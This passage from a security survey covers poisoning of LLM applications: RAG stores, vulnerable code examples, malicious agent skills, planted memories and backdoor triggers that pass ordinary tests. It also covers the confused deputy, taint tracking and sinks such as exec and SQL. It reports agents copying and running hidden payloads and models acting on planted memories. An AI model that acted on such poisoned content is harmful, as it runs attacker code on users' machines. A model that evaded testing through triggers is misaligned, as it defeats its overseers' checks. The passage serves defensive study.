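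These rates are better evidence of how well the planted documents persuade a model than of how easily they are retrieved. For two of the three question sets, the researchers indexed at most 200 clean passages, out of millions in the original collections. They planted one document for each of 100 questions, so poison made up between a third and nearly half of those two indexes. The third set had 9,139 clean passages and the lowest ASR, at 0.61 to 0.63. Its questions also differed, so the size of the index may not be the reason.

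A poisoned store can have a trigger too. In AgentPoison and Phantom, two attacks that the survey covers, the attacker tunes documents so that the retriever fetches them only when the request contains the trigger. Unlike a backdoor trained into the model, this kind of attack ends when the documents are removed.

### Example code with a flaw in it

Poisoned documents come closer to causing remote code execution (RCE) when a coding assistant retrieves them as examples and models its own code on them than when they only cause a wrong answer to a factual question, which doesn't run any code.

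In CodePoisonRAG, the attacker guesses a task that programmers will request, such as downloading a log file, and finds secure public code that performs it. This code checks untrusted input before passing it to a sensitive operation, called the sink. The attacker replaces the check with an operation that looks useful but lets dangerous input through, and leaves the code's purpose and structure otherwise unchanged. The attacker then adds a comment claiming that the code is safe and publishes it somewhere the victim may later collect examples. The attacker never sees the victim's store, retriever or model.

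Gadey and colleagues made 85 of these items, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covering ten classes of weakness. They added them to a corpus of 12,053 entries of repaired code, so poisoned items made up 0.7% of the total. For all 85 matching requests, the poisoned item was among the three examples given to the model. Three open-weight models then reproduced the chosen weakness in 68 to 79 of the 85 cases, an attack success rate of 0.80 to 0.93.

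They repeated the test with CodeGuarder, a defence that retrieves security advice and adds it to the model's input. CodeGuarder barely affected retrieval, and 84 of the 85 poisoned items still reached Code Llama. But the advice changed what the models wrote, and the ASR fell to between 0.40 and 0.71. The table shows the number of successful attacks without CodeGuarder and then with it, for all the items and for three weaknesses that can lead to RCE.

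| Weakness | Items | Qwen 3.5 9B | Code Llama 13B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes | 85 | 68, then 34 | 79, then 60 | 68, then 51 |
| Code injection | 10 | 10, then 9 | 10, then 8 | 10, then 9 |
| Operating-system command injection | 5 | 5, then 3 | 5, then 2 | 5, then 5 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 10 | 5, then 3 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 4 |

Code injection is one of the most direct routes to RCE because the program evaluates untrusted input as code. Every model reproduced it every time, and CodeGuarder prevented only 4 of the 30 cases. Unsafe deserialization, where a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, was much harder to plant. Gadey and colleagues suggest that the models often replaced it with a safer method. Each class had only five or ten items, so one or two different outcomes would change these rates considerably.

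Code Llama produced the weakness in 79 of 85 cases with the false safety comments and in 77 with the flawed code alone. Both extra cases were SQL injections, and two cases are too few to show that the comments had any effect.

Poison did not cause all of the 79 cases, however. When the researchers replaced the poisoned items with the original sound code, Code Llama still wrote the target weakness in 25 of 85 cases. Poison raised the number for code injection from 1 case in 10 to all 10, but for command injection only from 3 in 5 to all 5.

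Similarity scores also suggest that the models were copying the poisoned items. On CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two pieces of code are, Qwen's answers averaged 0.594 against the poisoned items and 0.169 against the sound originals.

GLM-5.1 judged whether each answer contained the weakness, and the rates depend on the choice of judge. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged the same answers from Qwen, the ASR was 1.00 instead of 0.80 without CodeGuarder, and 0.61 instead of 0.40 with it. Nobody tried to exploit the generated programs. The researchers also tested only small models with reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial coding assistants.

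The attack assumes that the victim collects code from the source the attacker poisoned and adds it to the store without checking each item carefully. The attacker also has to anticipate the task. The exact wording of a request mattered little. When the researchers rephrased the requests, all 85 items still reached the model and 78 attacks succeeded. But each original request was designed to match its poisoned item by describing what the item did.

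An attacker who guesses the user's task wrongly will usually fail because the application won't retrieve the poisoned item. In a test on 50 unrelated programming tasks from another benchmark, a poisoned item reached the model in 8 cases. Six of those 8 answers were vulnerable, but the researchers don't report how often the model would have written vulnerable code for these tasks without the poisoned items.

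### Documentation that recommends the attacker's package

In the ImportSnare attack, the attacker plants poisoned documentation instead of flawed code. According to Gadey and colleagues, the documentation promotes a package that the attacker controls, and the model then writes a program with an import, a line of code that brings that outside software into the program.

This route to RCE has fewer steps than a planted flaw. The attacker doesn't have to find the finished product and send it an exploit, because the package can run the attacker's code when someone installs it or starts the program. The attack still depends on a developer who accepts the suggestion or an agent that installs whatever its code needs. Unlike a missing check, the package's name also appears in the program, where a reviewer can look it up.

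### Skills that an agent copies from

Coding agents can load skills, which are packages of guidance, example code and scripts for a particular kind of task. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public marketplace lists more than 630,000 skills and requires no security review. Attackers can also target other files that agents read for guidance, such as llms.txt on websites and AGENTS.md in software projects.

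A malicious skill could order the agent to do something harmful, but well-trained models often recognise such orders. Qu and colleagues instead placed the harmful operation inside example code and configuration templates. An agent that treats these as the correct way to do a job may copy them into its own work and run the result. Security experts wrote 81 starting skills, which Claude Opus 4.6 expanded to 1,070. The full collection covered 15 categories of attack, including credential theft and remote control of the machine.

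The researchers tried all 1,070 skills on eight combinations of model and agent framework, the software that gives the model its tools and enforces limits on them. The table gives shares of all trials.

| Framework and model | Wrote the harmful code but didn't run it | Ran it | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
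| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

Qu and colleagues define the bypass rate as the share of payloads the model wrote into code plus the share it ran. This rate ranged from 11.6% to 33.5%. For RCE, the share that ran is more informative. It differed greatly between frameworks even with the same model. The largest difference was for GLM-4.7, which ran 2.4% of the payloads in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands.

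Technical errors kept MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands from completing 690 of its 1,070 trials. It ran the payload in 273 trials, which is 25.5% of all trials and 72% of the 380 it completed. The 25.5% figure is probably too low, but 72% isn't a reliable estimate for the full set because the failed trials may have differed from the others.

A payload can also run without starting the attacker's own program. Nearly half of the skills attacked the software supply chain, for example by changing where a computer gets its packages. The only skill that succeeded with all three models in Claude Code wrote a short settings file that pointed Python's package installer to a server the attacker controls. The attacker's code would run only later, if the installer fetched a malicious package from that server.

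The researchers also wrote the same kinds of attack as explicit instructions and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The model carried out none of them, but it ran 25 of the 1,070 payloads hidden in examples. This shows that an attack hidden in an example can work even when the same kind of attack fails as an explicit instruction. However, the difference is only 2.3 percentage points, and the researchers didn't run the comparison on the more vulnerable combinations.

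Qu and colleagues assumed that the agent had already loaded the poisoned skill, and they used the skill's own description in each test request. Their results therefore don't measure how often agents would find a poisoned skill in a marketplace. A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, flagged 90.7% of the skills, but 2.5% got past both the analyser and the model's own refusals. After the researchers reported their findings, the framework developers confirmed four vulnerabilities and had fixed two by the time of the paper.

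### What a planted memory does later

Someone usually chooses what to index in a document store, but agents with long-term memory often decide for themselves what to save. They may save text that an attacker wrote in a web page or message.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this process with two equations. Each session is one task, and memory starts out empty:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t. The function U represents how the agent updates its memory, and τₜ is the record of the session, including everything the agent's tools returned. When a new request xₜ arrives, the search function ρ fetches relevant entries cₜ from the memory that earlier sessions left.

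Suppose the operations assistant reads a web page while investigating an incident, and the page falsely claims that a certain kind of server needs a particular setup script. The page is part of that session's record, so the assistant may save the claim as a useful note. A month later, an engineer asks for help with such a server, and the assistant retrieves the note and recommends the script. By then, the page may no longer exist, the engineer may never have seen it, and nothing suspicious happens in the session where the harm occurs.

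The attacker now needs a third event, because the agent has to save the poison before it can retrieve it:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, given saved) × P(used, given retrieved)

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a memory system may summarise, filter or rewrite what it saves, which could remove the part the attacker needs. In the attack it describes, the attacker therefore tests the poison on copies of typical memory systems and revises it according to the stage at which it fails.

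*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured all three stages. An assistant read a document, web page or code repository written to make it save a false memory about its user. The saving rate reached 99.8% on GPT-5.5. In the tests of agents' actions, the assistants retrieved the false memory for 94% to 98% of later requests closely related to the attacker's goal, but for only 13% to 18% of more distant ones. After retrieving it for a closely related request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on it in 60% of cases and Gemini 3.1 in 89%.

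The success rate for the whole sequence of saving, retrieving and using the memory varied much more. When a separate memory manager handled retrieval, attacks on agents' actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases for closely related requests, and in at most 5% for distant ones. If an assistant had always saved the memory, even the lowest rates for retrieval (94%) and use (60%) would have given a success rate of about 56%. Because the rate fell as low as 3%, some models seem to have rarely saved the memory, unless the separate manager changed how retrieval worked.

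The researchers also picked 25 attacks that had worked in earlier tests and tried them by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of them. Because of that selection, this is not a typical success rate, but it does show that commercial assistants will save a memory that an outsider wrote.

An agent that retrieves a false memory may still ignore it. *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project by Arora and Menon, trained an attacker that became good at planting memories the agent would retrieve. The agent frequently saw the false value but still gave the true one, because it could look up the true value with a tool. An agent cannot look up the truth about many of the claims that would help an attacker, such as a user's supposed preference or a company's supposed procedure.

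Other attacks don't need a web page. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* introduced MINJA, in which the attacker just uses the agent normally. The attacker's queries lead the agent to save records containing bad reasoning, which it later retrieves as examples when it answers a different query. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, a January 2026 paper cautioned that MINJA's reported success rates came from idealised conditions. *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants false records of past experience, which the agent imitates whenever it meets a similar task. The attack needs no trigger, so defenders have no unusual phrase to search for.

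*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which text can enter an agent's memory. In the paper's tests, agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit. Saving less may reduce this risk, but the agent would then remember less for its user.

### Attacks that look harmless until late

The delay makes memory attacks hard to test for. Researchers at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers describes the work in an article that Stuff republished.

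Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass checks of individual steps because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they succeeded, so a tester who stopped when the agent's behaviour improved would have wrongly concluded that the attack had failed.

The author recommends testing an agent over a whole series of interactions. The findings support that, but they don't show how common such attacks are because, as the Russian article *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) points out, the researchers constructed the attacks themselves.

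The same article describes how Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, tested an attack on a working product. The team used prompt injection to alter an Amazon Bedrock agent's session summaries, and the malicious instructions carried over into later sessions.

Companies already try to influence assistants' memories, though to gain recommendations rather than RCE. Microsoft (2026) found links that open an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt meant to change how it remembers and recommends sources. How well this works varies between assistants and has changed over time. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, reports that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely.

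### Where poisoning a store is also prompt injection

Planted text is also a prompt injection only if it gives the model an instruction. Lu and colleagues distinguish ToxicRAG's false claims from prompt injection in the same way. The table applies this distinction to several cases.

| What the attacker supplies | Does it poison a store? | Is it prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| An indexed page that tells the model to run a command | Yes | Yes |
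| A saved memory that tells the agent to obey a certain sender | Yes | Yes |
| A maintenance page with a harmful step in its procedure | Yes | No |
| Example code with a missing check | Yes | No |
| A false memory about what the user prefers | Yes | No |
| An instruction typed into a chat that the application doesn't save | No | Yes |

A filter that looks for instructions will miss a false fact or a flawed example, because neither contains an instruction. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection don't adequately cover memory poisoning. In CodePoisonRAG, the request was legitimate and the example looked like ordinary code, so a defender would have had to notice the flaw in the code.

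Skills are harder to classify because an agent is supposed to follow them. An instruction to upload the user's files is a prompt injection even though it appears among legitimate instructions. The examples in Qu and colleagues' skills contain no instructions, but the agent treats them as guidance on how to do the job, so they can have the same effect.

An attack on memory can also start as a prompt injection and become poisoned data. For example, a web page might tell an assistant to remember that its user trusts a certain package source, but the saved memory may contain only the false claim about the user. A filter that checks for instructions might catch the attack when the assistant reads the page, but it would miss it in the memory later, because the claim looks like an ordinary preference.

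## What it means for an application to trust a model

A backdoor or a poisoned page gives the attacker control over some of the model's output. Whether that output runs as code depends on the application around the model. People often say that a vulnerable application trusts the model too much, but "trust" can mean several things, and the attack doesn't need all of them.

### Belief, authority and the missing check

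A person can trust a model by believing that its output is accurate, as when an engineer accepts the assistant's explanation of why a disk is full. An application can also trust a model by giving it authority, so that the model's output triggers operations that run with the application's permissions. The operations assistant has this authority because its backend passes the model's commands to a shell. Finally, an application can trust a model by acting on its output without an independent check that could block harmful output.

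Developers choose separately how much authority to give a model and how strictly to check its output. An assistant might have a powerful shell behind a strict filter, or no filter and only a tool that tells the time. Remote code execution requires a path from the model's output to something that runs code, with no check along the way that would stop the attacker's command, but it doesn't require anyone to believe that the model is right.

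Security guidance similarly distinguishes overreliance from improper output handling. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* (2025) describes overreliance as users trusting a model's content too much and failing to verify its accuracy. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man contrasts this with improper output handling, which concerns how software treats the output rather than whether people trust its accuracy.

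The definitions still overlap. OWASP's earlier entry on overreliance, *LLM09*, covers "people or systems" that trust a model's information without oversight. But a program does not judge whether information is accurate, so if it relies on output without oversight, it is missing a check.

| Sense of trust | What it means | Closest OWASP risk | Does the attack need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Someone thinks the output is accurate | Overreliance | No |
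| Authority | The output can set off operations with the application's permissions | Excessive agency | Yes |
| No check | Nothing independent can stop a harmful output | Improper output handling | Yes |

### Two applications that separate the senses

Suppose an application's developers doubt their model. They have seen it invent command options, and they display a warning under every answer. But to meet a deadline, they connected its output to a shell without a filter. If a poisoned page leads the model to write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script, the shell will run it despite the developers' doubts, because the program doesn't check the model's commands.

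The developers of a second application believe that their model is flawless. The model reads incident reports and answers with one of three values: restart the service, clear old logs, or call an engineer. If the answer exactly matches one of these values, the program performs an operation that the developers wrote in advance. It rejects anything else. Poisoned data could still make the model choose the wrong value, and a needless restart can do damage. But the attacker can't run their own code this way, because none of the model's text reaches the shell.

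The comparison protects the second application. A prompt that only asks for one of three values would not protect it, because a poisoned model might answer with something else.

Believing that a model is reliable can still explain why a check is missing. Developers who believe this have less reason to build one, and a person assigned to approve commands may stop reading them. On a separate page about overreliance, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that people may assume "the AI checked it". But a reviewer who distrusts the model leaves the application just as exposed if they approve everything out of fatigue.

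Common software for building agents lets a model call tools but leaves the developer to check whether each call should be allowed. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call is allowed, given the values the model has filled in.

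Checking the format of those values doesn't solve the problem, because a correctly formatted account number may belong to the attacker. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's normal process carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. A format check would help even less with a shell tool, since any command is a valid string. Mellafe Zuvic presents these behaviors as design choices rather than vulnerabilities, because developers can add the missing check themselves.

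He also summarises a test of 27 models that read planted instructions. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Choosing a better model can therefore make a harmful call less likely, but an application that doesn't check calls will carry out a harmful one whichever model wrote it. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the leaders of the OWASP project advise developers to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the system so that nothing important breaks when it happens.

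### Whether poisoning creates trust or exploits it

Poisoning usually exploits trust that the application's developers have already granted. The company connected its operations assistant to a shell before the attacker edited the maintenance page. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment knows nothing about the finished application and relies on a developer to give the agent a terminal. In both cases, the poison changes what the model sends through a connection that someone else set up.

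Mellafe Zuvic argues that the same check can stop either a backdoored model or a prompt injection, since both end in a proposed tool call. The check must use rules that the model can't change, but it doesn't have to detect the poison.

Poisoned data can help create trust when the attacker can influence something the check depends on. For example, a false comment saying that code is safe might persuade a reviewer to accept the code. Gadey and colleagues tested such comments only on the models that wrote the code, not on reviewers.

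Suppose a company's operations assistant asks an engineer to approve each new command, but skips this step if its saved notes show that someone has already approved it. An attacker who plants a false approval in those notes removes the check for that command. The company made this possible by storing approvals where text from outsiders could end up.

Some applications use a second model to review the first one's output. If both models learned from the same poisoned data, a trigger planted in that data could make the first write a harmful command and the second approve it. A poisoned page could also mislead both models if both read it.

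*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes systems in which agents with few permissions retrieve information, review agents evaluate it, and agents with more permissions act. An agent can summarise untrusted text and forward it to a more powerful one. If a poisoned reviewer approves the text, the final agent receives it with an endorsement that the attacker arranged. The developers, however, had already decided to treat the reviewer's verdict as permission.

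### The argument from testing

Developers may leave out a check because the model has done well in tests. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model produced no harmful output in its tests.
2. The tests resemble the requests it will receive in use.
3. Therefore, harmful output will be rare in use, and the application can act on what the model writes.

This is reasonable if both premises are true. Let h be the share of requests in real use that lead to harmful output. The chance that n randomly chosen requests all pass is

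P(all pass) = (1 − h)ⁿ

If h is 1%, the chance that 300 requests all pass is about 5%. So a tester who sees 300 passes can be fairly confident that h is below 1%, if the requests are a random sample of real ones.

A backdoor leaves the first premise true, since a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests as well as a clean one. The trigger defeats the second premise because requests in use may contain it while the tests don't. If harmful output appears only with the trigger, then

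h = P(trigger in request) × P(payload, given trigger)

Testing a model without the trigger doesn't show how likely it is to write the payload when the trigger is present. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4B models never wrote the payload in response to ordinary terminal requests. But with the stronger poison design, they wrote it at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests that contained the ordinary trigger.

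Sampling real requests doesn't necessarily solve this. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none. A service that handles 100,000 requests a month would still receive about ten. If the attacker has to plant the trigger in something the agent reads, they can wait until testing is over to do it. In that case, past requests can't be used to estimate how often the trigger will appear.

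If the company named in Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger tested the agent on the company's own files and setup tasks, and someone read the agent's commands, a few dozen trials would probably expose the 4B model's backdoor. But the model's developer might never test those paths.

An application that checks each command before running it doesn't have to predict the model's behaviour from earlier requests, because it examines the command the model has written. The check could still fail for other reasons, such as a rule that permits too much.

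### Thompson's compiler and trust in other software

One objection is that this standard would rule out almost all software. Nobody tests a program on every possible input, yet companies run compilers, databases and operating systems that strangers wrote. If limited tests are good enough for those programs, they might be good enough for a model too.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes how that kind of trust can go wrong. He altered a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. When the compiler recognised the source code of the Unix login program, it produced a version that accepted both the correct password and one known to Thompson.

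Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so Thompson added a second one. It detected when the compiler was compiling its own source code and inserted both changes into the new copy. After compiling this version once, he could remove both changes from the source. The altered compiler would still insert them into any new compiler it built from the clean source, so the login program would remain compromised with no trace in any source file.

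The attack closely resembles a backdoor in a model because the compiler misbehaves only when its input contains a certain pattern, so tests on other programs wouldn't reveal the problem. The objection is right that people rely on software that their tests can't prove safe. But this is a reason to ask what else justifies their trust. The weakness of compiler tests doesn't make tests of a model more informative.

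Thompson suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. A company can often find out who maintains its compiler and who may change it. A model's training text comes from a vast number of people, many of them anonymous, and the model's developer can't vouch for them all. By Thompson's standard, a model trained on public web text therefore deserves less trust than a compiler from a known group.

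A model's output can also be easier to check than a compiler's. A company can't realistically examine every machine instruction that a compiler produces, but its backend can easily compare one short command with a list of permitted operations. Trusting the compiler therefore doesn't justify running the command unchecked. The objection is stronger for coding agents that write thousands of lines at a time. Reviewing all of that code takes a lot of work, so the application may have to rely more on limiting what the code can do.

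### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with authority that someone without that authority can misuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file.

Users could name a file to receive debugging output from the compiler. One user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

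Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, but it became dangerous when someone gave the compiler a new permission for a different purpose. Similarly, a model that suggests commands in a chat window becomes much more dangerous when a developer connects it to a shell, although the model hasn't changed.

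Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user could no longer overwrite the billing file just by passing its name to the compiler.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the problem for agents as a pair of conditions. If R is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, a confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent uses a resource for a user and

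(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer. The agent should have used the employee's permissions.

That remedy wouldn't protect the operations assistant from the poisoned page. The engineer who asks for help may well have permission to run commands on the server, in which case checking the engineer's permissions would let the attack through. The person who lacks permission is whoever wrote the poisoned text, and the conditions don't mention that person. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) gives a definition that fits better, in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal.

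The attacker's request is also harder to recognise than the one in Hardy's example. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that it arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, and that the model's decision depends on the prompt and partly on chance. Authority may also pass through several agents. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and a message in the inbox contains a request for payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had given the first agent permission only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

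Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He argues that developers can reduce this risk but can't remove it. He recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

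Under this rule, the operations assistant would lose its shell whenever it read a page that outsiders could edit. The rule is harder to apply to training data, because strangers' text influences how a model trained on the public web handles every request. Taken literally, the rule would never allow such a model more privileges than an anonymous web author. That limit is close to OWASP's advice to treat the model as any other user.

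A model with a backdoor has learned the attacker's behaviour, so it isn't confused in quite the same way as a model that reads a poisoned page. It is more like a Trojan horse. Hardy mentions this as a companion problem, in which a user lends authority to a program by running it. The confused deputy in that case is the backend, which has permission to run commands and can't distinguish the attacker's commands from others.

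### How data loses its taint inside a model

One way to protect a deputy is to track where its instructions came from. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally relates freedom from such attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence operations that should be protected from it. Taint analysis looks for this influence by marking data from untrusted sources and following the marks through a program to its sinks.

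To do this, a tool needs to know which inputs of each function affect the output. It can usually work this out from the function's code, but a call to a language model has no such code to read. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that two widely used tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, never mark a model's reply as a source of taint. When a model reads a poisoned maintenance page and produces a command, these tools therefore lose track of the taint and treat the command as safe. Marking every reply as tainted would avoid this but would also produce many false alarms.

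Their method, PRISM, estimates which inputs affect a reply. They write the call as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

where T is a prompt template, each p is a value that the program inserts into it, M is the model and o is its output. A value might be the user's question or a retrieved document. Since the researchers can't follow the value through the model, they compare it with the output and judge how much of it remains.

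| Level of preservation | Example from Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The phrase "GDP of France" reappears in the answer |
| Meaning | "Fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| Compressed content | A 500-word document becomes a two-sentence summary |
| A signal | A product review becomes a score of 4 |
| Nothing | A general instruction leaves no trace in the output |

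PRISM also separates three forms of output: natural language, structured formats such as JSON, and executable text such as code and shell commands. The form matters because a program might run an attacker's command if it arrives as a tool call, but not if the model only describes it in a sentence. The researchers developed 25 labels from these two dimensions and a review of real examples.

The researchers applied the labels to 8,119 pairs, each made up of a value inserted into a prompt and the resulting output. The prompts came from public Python applications. The researchers inferred plausible values from each program's code, then ran the prompts to get the outputs. Three models assigned the labels, and a label counted if at least two of them agreed. In 7.0% of pairs, every label indicated that the value had no influence on the output. PRISM treats an output as tainted if at least one tainted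 value has a label that indicates influence.

To test this, the researchers chose 353 pairs of an inserted value and a dangerous sink from 62 files. Human reviewers decided that in 110 of the pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could influence what reached the sink. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of real paths that the method found, and F1 combines the two.

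| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every reply as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Best model without PRISM's labels | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM, with GPT-5.5 analysing the code | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM is a clear improvement, although more than a quarter of its alarms were false. The rates imply 7 missed paths and 39 false alarms, but the paper's discussion of errors gives 17 of each.

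How often attacker-influenced content could reach the sink depended heavily on the type of output. The reviewers judged that it could in 7 of 8 pairs labelled as commands and 52 of 61 labelled as code, but in only 4 of 26 labelled as categories and 4 of 20 labelled as yes-or-no decisions. Most values in the full dataset had more than one label, so a prompt that asks for a category may also produce other text. The application with three fixed values is safer than these figures suggest because its program rejects any other output.

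PRISM also correctly classified six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw before and after their repair. After the repairs, the model ignored the attacker's content in five cases and refused to act on it in the sixth. This is encouraging, but the test had only 12 examples, and their labels depend on how the model behaved when the researchers tried them.

A backdoor could make those labels misleading, just as it could undermine the argument from testing. PRISM treats a value as harmless if the model ignores it in every trial, but the same field might contain the trigger in a later request.

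PRISM doesn't track influence from training data. It can follow a poisoned page's effect on the output because the page is one of the values p, but a backdoor is part of M. Suppose a trusted engineer supplies the ordinary trigger as part of a file path, and every other value in the prompt is also trusted. PRISM would find no tainted values and classify the output as clean, even if it were the attacker's command. To cover this case, an analysis has to treat the model's reply as a source of taint. Xu and colleagues describe a separate tool, TaintP2X, that does this and follows the reply to the sinks where it could do harm.

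## How model output becomes running code

A command in a model's answer does nothing until a program runs it. A chat window displays the command as text, while a shell runs it. The program that receives the output therefore determines whether the attacker's code runs, on whose machine, and how soon.

| What interprets the output | What the developer wanted | What is missing | Where the attacker's code runs |
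|---|---|---|---|
| A language evaluator or shell | Calculations, data analysis, server maintenance | A limit on what the text may do | Usually the application's server |
| A database | Answers about stored records | A limit on the kinds of query | The database server, if its features and permissions allow it |
| A browser | Neatly formatted answers | Removal of scripts before display | The browser of whoever views the answer |
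| A parser of tool calls | The tool's name and values in a usable form | A way to read values without evaluating them | The server that runs the parser |
| A package installer | The outside software that a program needs | Confirmation that the package is the right one | Any computer that installs the package |
| A repository of accepted code | Less work for programmers | A review that would notice the attacker's code | Any computer that later builds, tests or runs the program |

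### Evaluators and shells

An evaluator is a function that runs text as program code. Python has two built in, eval and exec. Developers have sensible reasons to connect them to a model. For example, models can make arithmetic mistakes, so a framework (a library for building LLM applications) may prompt the model to write a short calculation in Python and then run it. But the evaluator will also run any other Python code it receives, including code that reads files or starts other programs.

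Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, searched 11 frameworks for paths that lead from the functions developers call to evaluators and shells. One of their examples is a LangChain function for asking questions about a table of data. It works like this:

1. The developer calls the function, which creates an assistant and gives it a tool that runs Python.
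2. A user asks a question, such as what the average sale was last month. The framework puts the question into a longer prompt that explains the task.
3. The model replies with a few lines of Python that would calculate the average.
4. The framework takes those lines out of the reply and hands them to the tool.
5. The tool passes them to exec, which runs them with the application's permissions.
6. The framework sends the result back for the user to see.

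In the tested version, nothing checked the code between steps 4 and 5. If a backdoor or a poisoned document led the model to write code that fetches and starts an attacker's program, exec would run that code just as it runs the calculation.

Paths like this one are usually short. In each of the 11 frameworks, the average path to an evaluator or shell was between two and six function calls long.

Template engines are harder to recognise as evaluators because developers think of them as formatting tools. They fill values into a prepared page, but many can also evaluate expressions in the template. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) describe an application that used the model's whole reply as the template, when it should have inserted the reply into a template as a value. An expression in the reply could then run an operating-system command on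 the server.

A few of the applications that Liu and colleagues tested ran the model's code in the user's browser, using a version of Python made for browsers. This protects the server, and the researchers write that it fundamentally removes the risk of RCE. In their attacks, though, the attacker was also the user and could only have harmed their own browser. With poisoned data, the attacker's code would run in someone else's browser, though the browser would restrict what it could do.

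### Databases and browsers

Many applications let users ask about stored records in ordinary language. The model turns the question into a query in SQL, the language of most databases, and the application runs it. In one chatbot that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, the database account could read every table and run any type of statement, so a plain request for the users table could become a working query. The developer could have used an account limited to reading a few tables.

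A harmful query usually steals, changes or deletes data. It leads to RCE only if the database can do more than handle records. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong et al., 2026) describes a flaw in the LlamaIndex framework where a query written by the model could create files of the attacker's choice. The attacker would still need another program to load or run such a file.

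A browser runs scripts that it finds in a page. If an application displays a model's answer without removing or disabling scripts, any scripts in the answer run with the viewer's access to that site. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat page in which a script could read the user's login token. Scripts in a browser can do much less than code on a server, but a stolen token can let the attacker act as the user. If the application saves the answer in a report or support ticket, the script may also run when other people open it.

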